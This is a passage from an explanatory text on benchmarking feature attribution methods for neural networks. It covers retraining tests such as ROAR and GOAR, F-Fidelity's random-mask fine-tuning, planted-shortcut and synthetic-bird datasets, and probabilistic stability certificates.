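2. Add a little noise and clean the result with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noisy images into realistic ones.
3. Retrain the classifier on the shifted images.
4. Count every image that has been misclassified at any strength of shift so far, since a larger shift can make images distinguishable again.

The second step prevents the retrained network from using the subtracted pattern to identify the class. Without this step, every attribution method appeared worse than a random one.

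Park and colleagues compared GOAR with a benchmark that takes the true importance of features from simple models such as logistic regression. On census income data, GOAR's results correlated at 0.97 with the overlap between each attribution method's top features and the truly most important ones. ROAR's correlation was −0.75, so it tended to rank worse methods higher.

However, GOAR treats scores as a direction in which to move the input, and Shapley values are not directions. For $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$ at $(1,5)$ with a zero baseline, the gradient is $(3,1)$ and the exact Shapley values are $(3,5)$. Moving the input one unit against the gradient lowers the output by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, while moving it one unit against the Shapley values lowers it by $14/\sqrt{34}\approx2.4$. The gradient therefore scores better, even though the Shapley values correctly divide the output of 8. In a logistic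 regression, the coefficients have the same direction as the gradient, so the benchmark favors gradients too. As expected, plain and smoothed gradients did best in GOAR's experiments. Park and colleagues accept pixel removal if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train on random masks instead of masks from the explanations. The masks then carry no information about the class, and one modified network can serve for every method under test. The procedure is as follows:

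1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their features missing at random.
2. Take the $s$ highest-scoring features and remove a random sample of them, never exceeding the share $\beta$ of the whole input.
3. Measure the average fall in accuracy over many samples.

With 196 patches and $\beta=0.1$, the test can remove at most 19 patches. If an explanation marks 60 patches and the test would normally remove half of them, the test removes 19 instead of 30. A companion test samples from the low-scoring features.

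Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding increasing amounts of noise to one explanation. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation between the test's ranking and that order when high-scoring pixels are removed, with signs arranged so that 1 means a perfect match and −1 means the order is fully reversed. The explanations are for ResNets trained on two datasets of small photographs.

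| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random sampling without fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, although sampling alone was enough in two of the three columns. On short film reviews, even ordinary removal recovered the right order, so fine-tuning gave no advantage.

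This validation compares versions of one explanation, but researchers usually want to compare different methods, whose maps differ in shape as well as quality. The limit $\beta$ controls only how many features are missing, so a random sample from a goldfish-shaped region is still concentrated in that region, unlike the masks used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copy may also rely on different features from the original.

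Hase and colleagues avoid the last problem by training the deployed text model itself to handle missing words. This changed the test scores considerably. For each input, they drew random sets of words, using up to about 1,000 model runs, and kept the set with the best score. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, these sets had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points for ordinary BERT models, meaning the models were slightly *more* confident with most words missing. The average was 15.4 for models trained on masked text, where lower is better. On yes/no questions, this training lowered comprehensiveness from 55.8 to 31.6.

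Hase and colleagues argue that the ordinary models' better scores are misleading, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes confidence to an extreme. Models trained on masked inputs give worse scores but a more meaningful test. Madsen and colleagues use masked fine-tuning for the same purpose, then search for the explanation that scores best.

In the same experiments, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This can happen even when LIME's scores are better than random, because the search selects sets by the test score itself, while LIME fits one linear model for all sets. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten.

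### Planting a feature that the network must use

Retraining tests still have to infer which features a network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues instead construct data for which they know the answer. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and made binary tasks from pairs of species:

1. Assign new labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them.
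2. Alter only the images with a positive new label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue.
3. Train a ResNet-34 on the altered data.
4. Measure the share of the total absolute attribution that falls in the region where the alteration can appear.

A network that ignores the alteration can do no better than chance. With 200 test images, the probability of getting at least 190 labels right by chance is below $10^{-43}$, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration. The same region counts for images without the watermark, because the watermark's absence is equally good evidence for the negative class. Some earlier tests with planted features did not guarantee that the network used them. In one, the background matched the class perfectly, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network could also classify the animals without the background.

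Of 100 networks, 70 reached 95% accuracy. SHAP did best among five methods that included LIME and Grad-CAM, but on average only 69% of its attribution fell in the correct region. The target was close to 100%, and an evenly spread map would have scored 40% because the region covered 40% of the image.

That target is a little strict, because SHAP explains the network's output, including its confidence, which can depend on the rest of the image even though the label cannot. The measure also adds up absolute values, so small errors accumulate. If the altered region scores 0.5 in total and 250 other segments each score 0.001 or −0.001 through sampling noise, the region's share is only $0.5/0.75\approx67\%$. The result shows that these maps would often mislead a reader, but not whether the cause is the definition of the scores or their estimation.

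A planted shortcut also differs from the evidence that networks ordinarily use, because it is the only useful feature and occupies a known region. Natural photographs contain redundant evidence, as Hooker and colleagues' random control shows. A method could pass the planted test and still handle correlated features or interactions badly. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses the only useful feature is unlikely to do better when there are hundreds. The test is most realistic for its original purpose of finding artefacts such as a hospital's watermark on X-rays.

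### Synthetic birds and hand-built networks

With computer graphics, researchers can remove a meaningful part of an object without leaving a hole in the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a bird's beak, they render the scene again without it.

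The training set includes birds with missing parts. For these images, the correct output assigns equal probability to every species that has all the visible parts. Images with parts removed are therefore in-distribution for a network trained this way. Hesse and colleagues used the dataset to test 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

One test by Hesse and colleagues removes each part in turn and compares the drop in the output with the part's attribution. This ground truth is occlusion applied to whole parts, so occlusion with the same parts would score perfectly by definition. Like occlusion, it can miss the importance of redundant parts, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do.

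Another of their tests handles redundancy better. The designers know every set of parts that is sufficient to identify a species, and an explanation gets a full score if it includes every part in at least one of these sets. But an explanation that shows one sufficient set, such as the beak, still passes if the network relied on another, such as the tail.

*AttributionLab* (2023) closes this gap by designing the network as well as the data. It sets the weights by hand, so the inputs the network uses are known. The paper concedes that such synthetic setups "may appear primitive" beside real networks, and presents them as a laboratory check before a method goes into use. Knowing the network's formula still does not determine how to divide credit among inputs that interact.

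### Guarantees about a set of features

A stability certificate covers a narrower property than the accuracy of the scores, but one that can be checked. Suppose an explanation selects a set $S$ of features, and the network predicts a class from $S$ with all other features masked. The explanation is stable up to $r$ if revealing any $r$ or fewer of the masked features leaves that class unchanged.

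Checking every set is usually impossible. With 150 hidden patches, there are already about $10^{15}$ ways to reveal ten. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* therefore estimates the share of sets that preserve the prediction:

$$\tau_r(S)=\Pr_T\big[\mathrm{class}(x_{S\cup T})=\mathrm{class}(x_S)\big],$$

where $T$ is a random set of at most $r$ hidden features. By a standard bound on sampling error, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ random sets are enough to estimate $\tau_r$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, however large the input is.

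Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove the stricter version for a smoothed network. Smoothing keeps each feature in the explanation with a small probability $\lambda$, runs the original network on what remains, and averages the outputs over many random draws. Revealing $r$ more features can affect a draw only if it keeps at least one of them, which happens with probability at most $r\lambda$. No class probability can therefore change by more than $r\lambda$, and the prediction is safe if

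$$p_1-p_2>2r\lambda,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest class probabilities. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a gap of 0.9, the guarantee covers up to four further features. A smaller $\lambda$ extends it, but the network then has to recognise the image from even fewer patches. The proof also applies to the smoothed network, so it helps most if people use that network for the predictions themselves.

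Neither version of the certificate measures importance. In the image with two goldfish, either whole fish is a stable explanation, because revealing more of the image leaves that fish visible. The certificate does not show whether the network relied on one fish or both, and it does not score the head and tail separately. The complete input is also stable, since nothing remains to reveal, so a certificate is useful only if the set of revealed features is small.

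A high $\tau_r$ can hide a decisive feature. Suppose that revealing one patch out of 150 always changes the prediction, and revealing any of the others never does. A random set of ten patches contains that patch with probability $10/150$, so about 93% of such sets preserve the prediction.

Certificates also depend on how the network behaves on masked inputs. If a network labels every mostly hidden brain scan "healthy", a few patches from the border of a healthy patient's scan can form a perfectly stable explanation of that label, even though the network would have given the same label without them.
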